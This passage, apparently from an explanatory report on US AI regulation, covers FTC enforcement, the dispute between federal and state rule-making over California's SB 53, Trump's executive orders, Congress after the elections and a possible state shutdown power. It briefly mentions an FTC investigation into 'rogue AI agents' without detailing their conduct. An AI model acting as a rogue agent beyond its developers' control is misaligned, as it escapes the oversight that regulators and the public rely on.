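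The promises could still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised controls it didn't have would risk FTC action. The FTC was already investigating several AI developers when the companies signed the accord. Singh calls this investigation the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. Like Bonta's subpoena, it relies on a general power that predates frontier models. Such powers help officials find out what went wrong after an incident, but they don't set requirements for developers beforehand.

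### The case against binding rules

The administration's main argument is that binding rules would slow American companies while China catches up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes federal concern that overregulation would discourage AI development. This is a serious argument against rules that would delay American models but not Chinese ones, since Chinese developers are close behind. It is much weaker against SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and follow plans that many of them already had.

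The administration also objects to states making the rules. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump argued that 50 different sets of rules would be hard for companies, especially start-ups, to follow, and that some states were trying to regulate conduct outside their borders. A Californian rule on training or release can change a model for the whole country, even though people in other states did not elect California's legislature. Foreign governments could make the same complaint about federal rules set in Washington.

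So far, though, states have mostly copied one another. KPMG suggests that their laws could become a national standard in practice because their aims are similar. That would reduce the cost of having several laws, but developers would still face different deadlines, definitions and officials.

Federal politicians have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then failed to put a similar ban into that year's defence bill. In December Trump issued an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funding from states. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law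 conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law.

SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least as strict. The law also does not apply where valid federal law overrides it. KPMG says it is unclear whether these provisions will protect SB 53 from a challenge.

Wiener called it "absurd" for the administration to avoid regulating AI and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The criticism is fair if the administration wants no binding rules. But its export order against Anthropic shows that it will restrict a model when it sees a threat to national security. It seems to object more to permanent rules that would limit its own discretion. Without such rules, developers can't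 know in advance which models the government will stop, and the public has no assurance that it will stop a dangerous one.

### After the November elections

The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress makes a federal law more likely, but Trump can still veto it. Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override the veto, far more than the Democrats have.

Congress can investigate without Trump's signature. Mission Local reported in September that its members had demanded important records from OpenAI with little success. From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees and can issue subpoenas. They will also have more influence over CAISI's budget, though Trump would have to sign the spending bills.

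A federal compromise could weaken California's position. Some Democrats, including Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, would prefer to regulate AI at the federal level. Developers also want a single national standard, and Republicans could demand an end to state AI laws in return for supporting one. Federal rules that required independent testing would cover every American developer and be harder to escape than a state law, but if the rules only repeated the promises in the September accord, they could prevent California from enforcing anything stronger.

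California is unlikely to have its own shutdown power before then. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign a bill based on the recommendations. Moses notes that new Californian laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A shutdown law passed in 2027 would therefore normally take effect in January 2028.
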